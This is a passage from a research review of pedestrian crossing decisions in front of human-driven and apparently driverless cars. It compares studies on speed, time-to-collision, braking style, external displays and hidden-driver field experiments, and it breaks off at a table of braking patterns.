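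The critical gap, defined here as the gap a person would accept half the time, averaged 3.57 s at 30 km/h and 2.98 s at 50 km/h for the 48 students in the analysis. In metres, it rose from 29.7 to 41.3, so the students were not relying on distance alone. When Petzoldt replaced the true TTC with each student's own estimate, the critical gap was 3.80 s at 30 km/h and 3.70 s at 50 km/h, and the difference was no longer significant. Misjudged arrival times could therefore explain the whole speed effect.

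The estimates were noisy, though. Petzoldt's test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.6 s for the remaining difference, which includes an effect about as large as the original 0.59 s. Students' estimates also predicted their crossing decisions less well than the true TTC did.

In the second experiment, 44 people aged 20–45 or 65–80 watched film of a real car on an airport taxiway. When Petzoldt replaced the true TTCs with the participants' estimates, the speed effect fell to less than a sixth of its original size but did not disappear. At 30 km/h, older people needed a gap about 1.6 s longer than younger people, while at 50 km/h the two groups needed almost the same gap. This age difference in sensitivity to speed disappeared when Petzoldt used the estimates, which suggests that older people have trouble estimating arrival times rather than that they ignore speed.

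The data can rule out the simplest rules. Looming is roughly w/(v·TTC²), so if pedestrians use a fixed looming threshold, their critical gap in seconds is inversely proportional to the square root of speed. Under a distance rule it is inversely proportional to speed, and under a TTC rule it stays the same. The next table uses each rule to predict the critical gap at the higher speed from the one measured at the lower speed, then compares the prediction with the result. The Leeds values are interpolated from the acceptance rates above.

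| Experiment | Speeds | Gap at lower speed | Distance rule | Looming threshold | TTC rule | Observed at higher speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petzoldt, first experiment | 30 and 50 km/h | 3.57 s | 2.14 s | 2.77 s | 3.57 s | 2.98 s |
| Cavallo and colleagues | 40 and 60 km/h | 3.74 s | 2.49 s | 3.05 s | 3.74 s | 3.18 s |
| Tian and colleagues (2022) | 40 and 56 km/h | 4.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.6 s | 4.2 s | 3.7 s |

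All three results lie between the looming and TTC predictions, and closer to looming. This does not prove that individual pedestrians respond to looming, because a group in which some people judge by time and others by distance could produce the same averages.

It is harder to determine whether people estimate an arrival time at all. Petzoldt concedes that the estimates may depend on distance, in which case the two explanations merge. Tian and colleagues doubt that pedestrians base crossing decisions on estimated arrival time, citing a 2017 study by Beggiato and colleagues in which speed affected arrival estimates and gap acceptance differently. According to the bounded optimal model, the speed effect may be a sensible response to imperfect eyesight rather than an error.

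Experiments that vary only speed and distance cannot settle which cue pedestrians use, because at constant speed the two fix the TTC. Varying vehicle size as well gives more information. A truck 2.5 m wide looms more than a car 1.95 m wide at the same speed and distance, so a pedestrian who decides by a looming threshold would need a gap about 13% longer. Earlier work that Petzoldt cites found that size affects both the gaps people accept and their estimates of when the vehicle will arrive. But people may also leave more room for a truck because it seems more dangerous.

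### Driverless vehicles at constant speed

The speed effect also appears in videos of a vehicle that looks driverless. In *Studying pedestrians' crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality*, Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues (2019) used a headset to show 55 people 360° videos of an ordinary car or an automated shuttle approaching at 10 or 20 km/h with a gap of 2 or 4 s. The shuttle could reach only 15 km/h in automated mode, so a human was presumably driving it in the 20 km/h videos. Participants less often intended to cross when the vehicle was slower, which surprised the researchers. However, for the same gap in seconds, the slower vehicle was closer. At a gap of 2 s, it was 5.6 m away, while the faster one was 11.1 m away.

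This result makes misjudged speed a less likely cause, because Rasouli and Tsotsos report that pedestrians can estimate speeds correctly below 45 km/h, and the effect was present at speeds far below that.

The type of vehicle did not significantly change people's intention to cross, although those who recognised the shuttle as automated were less inclined to cross overall. *Autonomy bias* isolates the effect of describing a car as self-driving. In British Columbia, 1,133 people rated clips of pedestrians interacting with human-driven cars, but the researchers told each person that a random half of the clips showed self-driving cars. On average, people rated the interactions in those clips as slightly less comfortable and safe, a difference equivalent to at least 0.4 s of passing time. That is not much smaller than the effect of speed on the critical gap in the experiments above, but opinions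 varied widely between people.

Attitudes also affect the gap people accept. In the 2026 survey on automated trucks, Ye and colleagues found that perceived risk had the strongest influence. People who trusted the trucks more perceived less risk, and those who often broke traffic rules accepted shorter gaps.

Road layout can also affect which gaps pedestrians accept. Ye and colleagues describe a 2019 virtual reality experiment by Woodman and colleagues, in which 28 people faced four automated vehicles in a row at 1 to 16 km/h. Participants were more likely to accept short gaps in a shared space without road markings than on a road with a pavement, even though they felt less safe there.

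### Why the extra crossings are dangerous

At equal TTC, pedestrians cross more often in front of faster cars. Tian and colleagues counted a crossing as unsafe if the second car would have reached the crossing point before the participant reached the far pavement. For 3 s gaps, 79.5% of crossings were unsafe at 25 mph and 90.6% at 35 mph. Because participants also crossed more often at the higher speed, unsafe crossings rose from about 19% to 25% of all trials with that gap.

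Many of these would have been near misses. In the 3 s gaps, participants needed on average less than 0.4 s more to reach the far pavement when the car arrived. The car was in the middle of the lane, almost 0.8 m from that pavement, so a typical participant would just have got out of its way. People may also take more risks in a simulator, where no car can hurt them.

Participants walked faster in short gaps, but the car's speed had no significant effect on how long they took to cross. They left themselves less time when the car was faster. In the 2 s gaps, those who crossed set off with an average of 2.16 s remaining at 25 mph and 1.98 s at 35 mph. With slow cars, people make the opposite mistake and wait when they could have crossed. In the experiment by Cavallo and colleagues, participants could have crossed in about a quarter of the gaps they refused at 40 km/h.

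A pedestrian's mistake is also harder to correct when the car is faster, because the car has to brake harder to stop from the same TTC. With a TTC of 3 s, stopping at the line requires a deceleration of 1.2 m/s² from 25 km/h and 2.5 m/s² from 55 km/h, even if the car starts to brake immediately.

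## Simulator experiments on braking

A pedestrian who decides not to cross in front of a car moving at constant speed has to wait for it to pass. If the car brakes, the pedestrian gets another chance to cross while it is slowing or after it has stopped. Engineers can choose when a driverless car starts to brake, how hard it brakes and where it stops. Experiments on gentle and aggressive braking usually change at least two of these together, or change the approach speed as well, so their results can seem to conflict.

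### Early and late braking from the same speed

In the Leeds braking experiment, Tian and colleagues varied when the car started to brake. Thirty people aged 20 to 67 each stood beside a simulated one-lane road, 4.2 m wide with an unmarked crossing, projected on the walls and floor of a room. Each trial began when the participant turned to the right and saw an empty blue saloon. The car was travelling at 25, 40 or 55 km/h and had a time to collision (TTC) of 3 or 6 s. It either kept its speed, braked immediately, or braked after a delay at constant speed (1.5 s if the TTC was 3 s, 3.4 s if it was 6 s). Every braking car stopped 2.5 m from the participant. Each person faced all 18 combinations twice, which gave 1,080 trials.

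| Starting TTC | Speed | Early braking starts at | Early rate | Late braking starts at | Late rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 25 km/h | 21 m | 1.32 m/s² | 10 m | 3.05 m/s² |
| 3 s | 40 km/h | 33 m | 2.00 m/s² | 17 m | 4.36 m/s² |
| 3 s | 55 km/h | 46 m | 2.69 m/s² | 23 m | 5.72 m/s² |
| 6 s | 25 km/h | 42 m | 0.62 m/s² | 18 m | 1.55 m/s² |
| 6 s | 40 km/h | 67 m | 0.96 m/s² | 29 m | 2.34 m/s² |
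| 6 s | 55 km/h | 92 m | 1.31 m/s² | 40 m | 3.14 m/s² |

Within each row, the late braking rate is more than twice the early rate. However, the lowest late rate (1.55 m/s²) is below two of the early rates in other rows.

Everyone crossed in front of the cars that braked. When the car kept its speed, hardly anyone crossed at a TTC of 3 s, but more than half did at 6 s. Many people also crossed early in front of braking cars that started 6 s away, but braking made no significant difference. Out of 180 trials per condition, there were 118 early crossings with early braking, 108 with late braking and 105 at constant speed. Tian and colleagues conclude that these people judged the gap and ignored whether the car was yielding. Their definition of an early crossing was broad enough to include people who set off when the early-braking car had already slowed from 55 to 34 km/h, yet early braking still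 did not clearly lead to more of them.

The people who waited tended to stay on the pavement until a late-braking car had stopped completely. When the car braked early, more of them set off while it was still moving, and it was on average 0.78 m farther away when they did.

Tian and colleagues describe this as crossing earlier. These pedestrians did cross earlier when measured by distance, but they probably did not save any time. The early-braking car stopped 1.5 or 3.4 s later than the late-braking one, which is how long the late-braking car had held its speed. A car braking at 1.31 m/s² takes about 1.1 s to cover its last 0.78 m, so setting off 1.1 s sooner makes up only a third of a 3.4 s delay.

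Early braking made early crossings safer. People who crossed early had a safety margin 0.86 s longer in front of an early-braking car than in front of the others. This was because the car was already slowing and took longer to reach them, not because they behaved more carefully. This is a reason to design driverless cars to brake early, even for pedestrians who pay no attention to braking.

### Telling whether a car is stopping

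After the crossing task, the same 30 people watched the approaches again in clips that ended with the car at one of four distances. They stayed on the pavement and said whether the car was stopping for them or keeping its speed and passing. They made 2,160 judgements in total.

Participants often thought slow cars were yielding when they were not. In the shortest clips of a car at a constant 25 km/h, nearly 90% of participants said it was stopping if it had started 6 s away, and 65% if it had started 3 s away. They corrected themselves as the car came closer. Participants may have expected cars to stop because two thirds of the approaches in the experiment ended in a stop, but this cannot explain why they made the mistake more often with slow cars.

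Yet hardly anyone had crossed in front of the constant-speed car that started 3 s away. Apparently, people don't step out just because they believe a car will stop, at least when it is 21 m away or closer. A wrong answer given from the pavement also had no consequences. Tian and colleagues nevertheless see a hazard here and advise developers not to let driverless cars routinely approach pedestrians at low speed unless the cars are going to yield.

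Tian and colleagues attribute participants' better recognition of yielding after early braking to evidence accumulation, but speed may also explain it. The clips of early and late braking ended at matching distances, where the late-braking car was still going faster. For example, when the cars started at 55 km/h with a TTC of 6 s, the early-braking car had slowed to 21 km/h by the time it was 15 m away, while the late-braking car was still doing 32 km/h. If people take a low speed as a sign of yielding, they will recognise yielding more easily after early braking even if they remember nothing about the approach. The advantage of early braking at matched values of tau's rate of change was only just significant (p = 0.047).

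An online study by Trommler, Ackermann and Krems, *A drift-diffusion model to explain vehicle deceleration detection of vulnerable road users*, also supports this. Its 62 participants watched videos of a car approaching at 20 or 40 km/h and pressed a button once they had decided whether it was braking. The car either kept its speed or braked from the start at 1.5 or 3.5 m/s². Participants recognised braking more accurately when the car was slow and constant speed more accurately when it was fast, as would be expected if a slow car tends to look like it is braking.

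Gentle braking at 40 km/h was the hardest to detect. A car braking at 1.5 m/s² loses 5.4 km/h in one second, which is 27% of its speed if it started at 20 km/h but only 13.5% at 40 km/h. Trommler and colleagues fitted an evidence accumulation model with one boundary for "braking" and another for "not braking". For gentle braking at 40 km/h, the evidence drifted towards "not braking", so a typical viewer would conclude that the car was not slowing. These estimates are preliminary, because the researchers had not yet checked how well the model reproduced the participants' answers.

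Simulator research followed up two video experiments from *Deceleration parameters and their applicability as informal communication signal* (Ackermann, Beggiato and colleagues, 2019), which measured how quickly people notice braking. People reacted faster when the car braked harder and when it was travelling more slowly. At 20 km/h, they also reacted faster when braking started late. At 40 km/h, many participants missed weak, late braking. Daylight made no significant difference, and the effect of the vehicle's size depended on when and how hard it braked.

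Although people reacted faster to hard braking, Ackermann and colleagues recommend that driverless cars brake smoothly and early. This advice is consistent with their results because they timed reactions from the moment braking began. At 30 km/h, a car that starts braking 40 m away does so 2.4 s earlier than one that starts 20 m away. Even if people take a second longer to notice the weaker braking, they still notice it sooner. However, they may not notice very weak braking at all, especially at higher speeds.

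Braking also makes a car pitch (its nose dips), which may help people notice that it is braking. In *Automated vehicles in urban traffic*, Dietrich, Tondera and Bengler of the Technical University of Munich combined six ways of approaching a pedestrian with external displays in virtual reality. Tian and colleagues cite this work and Ackermann's for the finding that pedestrians understand a car sooner if it brakes early and lightly and pitches strongly. Ackermann's reaction times do not support the claim about light braking. A strong pitch also normally requires hard braking, so a car that brakes lightly would have to pitch deliberately or brake firmly for a moment before easing off.

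Bazilinskyy, Sakuma and de Winter (2021) argue in *What driving style makes pedestrians think a passing vehicle is driving automatically?* that a virtual environment may not reproduce a car's pitch and speed faithfully. They used a real car on a test track instead.

### Crossing while the car is still slowing

Lee, Uttley and colleagues examined how many people cross while an approaching car is braking. In *Investigating Pedestrians’ Crossing Behaviour During Car Deceleration Using Wireless Head Mounted Display*, they asked 14 people wearing headsets to cross a 3.5 m wide lane between two virtual cars if they felt safe to. Both cars travelled at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40, 48 or 56 km/h), with 1 to 8 s between them. In half the trials the second car kept its speed, and in the other half it began to brake 32.5 m from the crossing path and stopped 2.5 m short of it.

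In the 1,008 braking trials, 51% of crossings happened before the car started to brake, 18% while it was braking and 31% after it had stopped. These shares depend heavily on the gaps the experimenters chose. With 1 or 2 s between the cars, the second car was already within 32.5 m when the first had passed, so crossing before it braked was hardly possible. With a gap of 7 or 8 s, most people could cross before braking began. The more general result is that few people cross while a car is slowing. Several other experiments have also found one peak in crossings before braking and another after the car stops.

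The faster the car, the more people crossed before it braked and the fewer crossed while it was braking. Since the stopping distance was always 30 m, faster cars braked harder. Lee and colleagues give rates of 2.72, 3 and 4.08 m/s², although stopping from 25 mph in 30 m takes only 2.08 m/s². They found it notable that people hesitated more in front of fast cars, because harder braking should have been easier to see. But a faster car was also fewer seconds away when it began braking, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the braking rate. People who crossed during braking started equally soon at all three speeds, so they had a smaller safety margin in front of faster cars.

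Participants also learned over the three blocks of 48 trials that each completed. With each block, more of them crossed while the car was braking and fewer waited for it to stop, but the share who crossed before braking did not change. The simulated car always stopped once it began to brake, and always at the same place, so participants who noticed this could safely act on the first sign of braking. Pedestrians in ordinary traffic can't rely on such a rule, so long simulator sessions with predictable cars may overstate how readily people cross in front of a slowing car. The same learning could occur with real driverless cars if a whole fleet brakes in the same way and local people get used to it.

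### Separating onset, rate and stopping place

When a car starts braking, how hard it brakes and where it stops depend on one another, so the experiments had to change two quantities at a time. The table shows which quantities changed together in each comparison, including three comparisons described below.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed together |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, early and late braking | Speed, stopping place | Onset, rate |
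| Lee and colleagues, three speeds | Onset, stopping place | Speed, rate |
| Lee and colleagues, yielding and joining a queue | Speed, onset | Rate, stopping place |
| Martín Serrano and colleagues, moderate and emergency braking | Onset, stopping place | Speed, rate |
| Martín Serrano and colleagues, emergency braking and not yielding | Speed, onset | Rate, stopping place |

None of these experiments changes one quantity alone. Ackermann and colleagues came closest by independently varying how hard the car braked and when it started braking. Viewers only had to notice the braking, so the car did not need to stop at the crossing line and the two could be varied separately. However, this task also means that the results do not show when people would cross.

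Harder braking does not always deter pedestrians. In *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) placed a red traffic light with a queue of cars 34 m beyond the crossing point, so that an approaching car might be slowing for the pedestrian or for the queue. Thirty people wearing headsets could cross in a 3 s gap between two cars travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h). The second car always started to brake 40 m away. In 24 of every 30 trials, it braked at 2.43 m/s² and stopped 3 m short of the crossing path. In the other six, it braked at 1.52 m/s² and drove past to join the queue.

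In 41% to 47% of trials, depending on the condition, people crossed when the car was still more than 39 m away, before they could have seen whether it would yield. Crossings that began when the car was between 6 and 39 m away can show how people responded to its braking. Without an external display, people crossed in this range in 21% of trials when the car was yielding and in 11% when it was not. They crossed about twice as often in front of the yielding car because it braked harder, enough to stop in time.

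Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that pedestrians can tell whether a braking car will yield. But the pedestrians may have responded only to the car's speed. By 15 m, the yielding car had slowed to 27 km/h while the other was still doing 37 km/h, and a slower car at the same distance is safer to cross in front of, whether or not it will yield.

Very hard braking had the opposite association in *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues, 2024). Fifteen people in Spain and 15 in Australia stood at the same virtual crosswalk, facing away from the road, and turned around when a driverless car was 30 m away. In the moderate condition, the car approached at 18 km/h and braked at 1.8 m/s². In the emergency condition, it approached at 30 km/h and braked at 5 m/s² from the same point. In a third condition,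 it approached at 30 km/h but braked at only 1.8 m/s² and stopped beyond the crosswalk.

In both countries, participants entered the lane when the car was farther away, and felt safer, if it braked moderately than if it made an emergency stop. This is weak evidence about the effect of braking, however, because both cars began to brake only about 7 m before their stopping point. For most of the approach, participants saw a car moving at a steady 18 km/h (moderate braking) or 30 km/h (emergency stop). When they turned around, the time to collision (TTC) was 6 s for the slower car and 3.6 s for the faster one, which alone could explain the difference.

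The emergency and non-yielding cars make a better comparison, because they approached identically until they braked. Participants entered the lane at a greater distance from the emergency car, which braked at 5 m/s², than from the non-yielding car, which braked at 1.8 m/s². As at the virtual traffic light, only the car that braked harder stopped in time. The order of trials may have contributed to the difference, since two of the three non-yielding trials always came last.

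Virtual pedestrians also stood at the crosswalk and crossed early, late or in between, and participants tended to cross when they did. Cautious virtual pedestrians raised participants' confidence more than gentler braking did. Spanish participants entered the lane when the car was farther away than Australians did in most conditions, including all those with moderate braking, but not when the car made an emergency stop and the virtual pedestrians waited. Martín Serrano and colleagues attribute the difference to culture, but other explanations are possible because each country had 15 participants and used a different headset model.

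People dislike late braking even when the car decelerates at much less than 5 m/s². In the test-track study, Bazilinskyy and colleagues had 24 employees and interns of the carmaker Nissan stand at a zebra crossing and rate a car that approached at about 27 km/h. The participants knew they were not to cross. They liked the car least, and found it least intelligent and most unsettling, when it started to brake 15 m before its stopping point, at about 2.0 m/s². They preferred a human driver's natural stop, which started at 30 m, at about 0.9 m/s². The hardest early braking in the Leeds simulator was stronger (2.69 m/s²) than the late braking they disliked, so the late start may have bothered people more than the rate.

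Braking can also be too drawn out. In another pattern, the car slowed early to 7 km/h and then crept forward, decelerating at about 0.2 m/s². Participants liked this less than the human driver's stop, and one complained that "there is no feeling of stopping because it moves forever". They disagreed about which patterns were automated. For the late stop, 22 answers were "automated" and 20 were "manual". Some participants imagined a rushed driver, and others imagined a machine that had noticed the crossing too late.

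Researchers can use a car that brakes unevenly to separate the effect of early braking from that of a gentle finish. Tian, Luo and Tan (2025), in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, showed 23 people in their twenties videos of a car that approached from 50 m away at 50 km/h and stopped where they were standing. Stopping evenly over that distance requires a deceleration of at least 1.9 m/s². The mild car braked evenly, the aggressive car braked later and harder, and a third car began like the mild one but finished like the aggressive one. Participants swiped up or down on a tablet throughout to show how willing they were to cross.

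In the last three seconds, people were less willing to cross in front of the car that braked mildly at first and hard at the end than in front of the car that braked mildly throughout. Braking early therefore did not reassure them if the car was still moving fast near the end. In interviews, they said this car had first seemed to yield and then left them unsure. After it stopped, their willingness to cross recovered more than it did with the car that braked aggressively.

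The scores one second after the stop are the easiest to interpret because all three cars were then standing still at the same place. At any given number of seconds before stopping, a car that brakes harder is both faster and farther away. Even after the stop, people were significantly less willing to cross in front of the aggressive car than in front of either of the others. They may have doubted that it would stay there, or they may just have needed time to swipe the score back up, since the aggressive car gave them less warning.

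### Displays on a braking car

The tablet study also tested whether a display can make up for harder braking. In half of the videos, a screen above the grille showed a green message in Chinese inviting the pedestrian to cross. The message raised willingness to cross with all three braking styles, reduced anxiety and perceived risk, and narrowed the differences between the styles. The increase in willingness became significant three seconds before the stop when the car braked mildly and a second later when it braked aggressively, perhaps because text is hard to read on a fast-moving car.

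The display did not fully cancel the effect of aggressive braking. One second after the stop, participants were still less willing to cross in front of a car that had braked aggressively than one that had braked mildly, even when both showed the message. Every car in the experiment stopped, so the message was always true and trusting it carried no risk.

At the virtual traffic light, some cars flashed their headlights when they began to brake, as British drivers often do to give way, and others showed a slowly pulsing band of cyan light around the windscreen. Both signals appeared whether or not the car was going to stop for the pedestrian, so either could mislead.

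| Crossings begun with the car 6 to 39 m away | Braking at 2.43 m/s², yielding | Braking at 1.52 m/s², not yielding |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 21% | 11% |
| Pulsing light band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

The unfamiliar light band made no significant difference. Flashing headlights raised crossings by about half or more in both columns, so people responded to them while still taking the braking into account. Of the experiment's 14 collisions, 11 happened with flashing headlights, 9 of them in the first two non-yielding trials of a block. These counts exclude one participant, whom the car hit in 17 of 18 non-yielding trials.

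Participants then became more careful, taking longer to start crossing as trials with flashing headlights went on, even when the car was yielding. Without a display, they started sooner, much as participants had in the earlier headset experiment. A signal that was wrong in a fifth of trials therefore reduced the benefit of yielding.

Some researchers argue that displays matter less once a car is visibly braking. In *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 40 students videos of a car approaching at 30 km/h with one of eight animated headlight designs. When the car kept a constant speed, the students chose to cross 31% to 67% of the time, depending on the design. When it braked to a stop, the range narrowed to 84% to 94%.

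The smaller range is partly a ceiling effect, because braking persuaded most people to cross whatever the lights did. The speed of the animation had the clearest influence. Fast animation raised refusals from 39% to 55% when the car kept a constant speed and from 7% to 15% when it braked. The effect during braking was half as large in percentage points, but the odds of refusing roughly doubled in both cases, so the lights still influenced people who remained unsure.

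## Street experiments with a hidden or distracted driver

Pedestrians face no physical danger from a simulated car, so some researchers have tested them with a real one. Most of these experiments are Wizard of Oz studies, in which a human secretly drives the car. If pedestrians judge only by the car's motion, they should accept the same gaps and respond to braking the same way whether or not anyone seems to be in control. A missing driver might instead make them more cautious in general, or change how much weight they give to distance, speed and braking. Few studies vary both the driver and the car's motion, which is necessary to detect a change in weighting.

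### How the deception works

For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues at Stanford hid the driver in a car-seat costume made of wire mesh and papier-mâché, with an ordinary seat cover pulled over it. The driver looked out through thin black fabric and steered with gloved hands at the bottom of the wheel. The car also carried fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car".

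Other teams put someone in the driver's seat who only pretended to drive. Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Interactions with Non-existing Automated Vehicles*, fitted a dummy steering wheel to the left side of a right-hand-drive Volvo. The person behind it could look at pedestrians, talk on the phone or read a newspaper while the person on the right drove. Rodríguez Palmeiro (2017), in *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles*, had the passenger drive with a joystick. At the German Aerospace Center, Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, instead darkened the windscreen and front side windows.

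How much pedestrians know in advance varies between studies. The Stanford pedestrians were passers-by who learned of the study only if they agreed to an interview afterwards. Lau and colleagues told their participants that the car was highly automated and that a hidden supervisor inside would intervene in an emergency. The deception usually works. At Stanford, 26 of 30 interviewees thought the car was driving itself, and only one of the 43 people in the German study did not believe it.

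Many of these studies record only whether people say they would cross. Finding the smallest gap a person accepts requires a car to come close without stopping, which is dangerous if the person steps out. The 13 participants in the 2016 Swedish experiment therefore stood at the kerb and turned towards the researcher when crossing would have felt uncomfortable. Turning away from the car can also protect the disguise, because a pedestrian who watches it pass may see through the side window who is driving.

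Lau and colleagues did let people cross, but warned them that the car would sometimes not stop and told them to go as soon as they recognised that it was yielding. Nobody stepped out in front of a car that kept going. But the instruction discouraged people from crossing before the car braked, as many do when the gap is large enough.

### Passers-by at Stanford

The Stanford car drove out of a campus car park across a pavement where pedestrians have priority. A coordinator radioed the hidden driver so that the car would arrive just as someone was about to cross. The cameras recorded 67 people, 49 at the car park exit and 18 at a traffic circle popular with cyclists. Of the 30 people interviewed, 24 had noticed that no driver was visible.

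On the first day, the car drove conservatively. On the second day, it approached faster, stopped later and then briefly moved again as the pedestrian was about to cross. Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided walking in front of it, both on the second day. Rothenbücher and colleagues conclude that people mostly treat a car that appears driverless like any other unless it does something unexpected.

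Later researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from this study than it can support. The Stanford team did not test the car with a visible driver, and judged from the videos whether people's paths looked normal. Yet *Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle?* (Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues, 2021) cites the study as finding no difference from a car with a visible driver. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues, 2018) gives late braking as an example of what disturbed the usual pattern, but the hesitation in the Stanford study came mainly when the car started again after stopping. Rothenbücher and colleagues report no speeds or braking rates, and the car's speed, braking and restart all changed on the same day, so nobody can isolate the effect of late braking.

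Other teams have also run field studies with hidden drivers. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses one such study to discuss whether cars need lights or displays to replace a driver's eye contact and gestures. *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023) reports that some pedestrians still gestured at a car with no visible driver, apparently to signal that they wanted to cross or to say thank you. They seem to keep their habits from ordinary traffic even when there is nobody to respond.

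### What people feel and what gap they accept

An inattentive driver affects how people say they feel. In the 2016 Swedish experiment, the Volvo approached at 7 km/h, and participants were less willing to cross when the driver was on the phone or reading than when the driver sought eye contact. The approaches with an empty driver's seat always came last, and the real driver remained visible on the right. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues point out that a similar experiment by Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2017) had only 12 participants and no statistical tests.

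In one experiment from the 2018 Swedish study, 24 people crossed a lane in a parking garage and rated how safe they felt from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). The moving car approached at about 12 km/h. When it yielded, it began to brake roughly 10 m from the corner where the pedestrian appeared and stopped 3 m from it, which requires a deceleration of about 0.8 m/s². In some trials, a strip of lights on the windscreen showed whether the car was about to yield or drive off. The table gives the median ratings.

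| Car's motion | Driver seeking eye contact | Driver reading a newspaper | Driver reading, lights on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching and braking | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Standing still | 5 | 4 | 5 |

When the car drove past before the pedestrian reached the lane, neither the driver nor the lights significantly affected participants' ratings. The driver apparently mattered when people had to know what the car would do next. One participant reported waiting until the car had completely stopped, so behaviour may have changed too, but Habibovic and colleagues analysed only the ratings.

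Their comparison probably exaggerates what pedestrians lose when a computer drives, because the attentive driver sought eye contact every time, while many ordinary drivers watch the road. The statistical test they name also assumes that the ratings came from different people, but each participant gave several.

In a smaller experiment from the same study, nine people stood at an imagined zebra crossing while the car with the newspaper-reading driver braked gently from 12 km/h over about 15 m (0.4 m/s²). Only one said they would start crossing before it stopped, and three said so when the lights were on. The experiment had no attentive driver for comparison.

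In a 2018 journal article, Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues reported an experiment on a closed road in Delft, where 24 people encountered an ordinary car and one that seemed to drive itself. The second car had a newspaper reader at the wheel or signs on its roof, bonnet or sides. Most participants noticed these differences and said the differences had influenced them, but neither their critical gap nor their self-reported stress differed significantly between the conditions.

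Participants may have overestimated how much the newspaper and signs affected them. But a sample of 24 could be too small to detect a slight change in the critical gap. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues suggest that participants may not have felt any danger or need to cross.

In a field experiment, Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017) gave 50 participants a reason to hurry by telling them that they were late for a job interview. The participants had to decide when to cross in front of a van with a screen that showed either a walk or don't-walk symbol or information about the van's speed. They took about as long to decide with the screen as without it. Although 76% reported seeing the screen, only 12% said that it influenced their decision. Clamann and colleagues think that people stuck to a strategy based on the distance gap. The experiment tested a display rather than the absence of a driver,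 so it supports the importance of distance only indirectly.

The car's speed may explain why the driver mattered in Sweden but not in these other experiments. At 7 km/h, a car three seconds away is less than 6 m from the pedestrian, who can see the driver's face. At 30 km/h it is 25 m away, and AlAdawy and colleagues found that people at that distance usually could not tell whether anyone was in the driver's seat. Habibovic and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schneemann and Gohl in which pedestrians relied on eye contact at low speeds and more on the vehicle's behaviour in faster zones. An inattentive driver may therefore matter in a car park but hardly at all on a street where pedestrians decide while the car is farther away.

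### Removing the driver in virtual reality

In virtual reality, researchers can empty the driver's seat without changing the car's motion at all. In the 2021 experiment by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, 20 people wearing headsets faced 108 trials each, though equipment failure cut two sessions short. Two cars approached at 30 km/h, 3.5 or 5.5 s apart, and participants could walk across between them. The driver of the second car looked ahead, looked at a phone or was missing. In half the trials, this car braked over 30 m and stopped 2.5 m away, which requires 1.16 m/s². (The published rate of 8.3 is actually the approach speed in metres per second.)

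Everyone crossed when the car yielded, so only the trials where it did not yield can show what affected the decision. In those trials, the odds of crossing in the 3.5 s gap were 0.08 times those in the 5.5 s gap. The odds were 1.24 times as high with no visible driver as with an attentive one, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.84).

These odds ratios can be roughly converted into time. If the log odds change evenly with the gap, each extra second adds ln(1/0.08)/2, or about 1.26, to them. The interval for the missing driver then ranges from the equivalent of a gap 0.15 s shorter to one 0.5 s longer. Any general reluctance to cross in front of an empty car was therefore probably small in this group of young adults.

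The experiment also tested whether the driver mattered more when participants could see the seat. With the glass removed from the virtual windows, they could spot a driver at 34 m on average. When the first car had passed, the second was 29 m away in the shorter gap, within that distance, and 46 m away in the longer one. If people used the driver as a cue, the effect should have been larger in the shorter gap, but Nuñez Velasco and colleagues found no such interaction. The driver changed average starting time by less than 0.1 s.

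Participants' feelings again differed more than their behaviour across the driver conditions. After the trials, they looked at pictures and rated the safety of crossing at 5.7 out of 7 with an attentive driver, 4.0 with no driver and 3.0 with a distracted driver.

The 12 of 20 participants who thought they were facing automated vehicles were less likely to cross (odds ratio 0.58) and started 0.24 s later when they did. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues write that this group crossed more, which contradicts their own odds ratio. Participants formed this belief themselves, so the 12 may have been more cautious than the other eight to begin with.

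The 2019 video study with the automated shuttle provides some evidence for that explanation. The 32 people who recognised the shuttle as automated intended to cross in 51.9% of trials, compared with 58.7% for the other 23. However, the difference between the groups did not depend significantly on whether they were watching the shuttle or an ordinary car. The more cautious group also trusted automated vehicles more, scoring 5.1 out of 7 against 4.3. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues suggest that this group may have trusted future vehicles while knowing the limits of present ones, but that does not explain why the group was also more cautious with the ordinary car.

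In the same study, the effects of speed and gap size did not differ significantly between the two vehicles. Together with the 2021 experiment, this suggests that pedestrians judge distance and speed the same way whether or not they think a human is driving. A missing or inattentive driver makes people feel less safe, and may make them wait longer when a car is close and slow. It is less certain whether it also changes how they respond to braking, because none of these experiments compared gentle and aggressive braking both with and without an attentive driver.

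### Braking in front of a real car

Two studies varied the braking of a real car that they presented as automated. Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, combined different braking patterns with an external display. According to Lau and colleagues, the car approached from the left and stopped 5 m from participants, who indicated how willing they were to cross but did not cross. The speeds in the last column are calculated from an approach speed of about 50 km/h, which the distances and rates imply.

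| Braking pattern | Braking starts at | Rate | Speed at 24 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 45 m | 2.4 m/s² | 34 km/h |
| Early and hard, then slow rolling | 45 m | 5.17 m/s² | 19 km/h or less |
| Aggressive | 24 m | 5.17 m/s² | 50 km/h |

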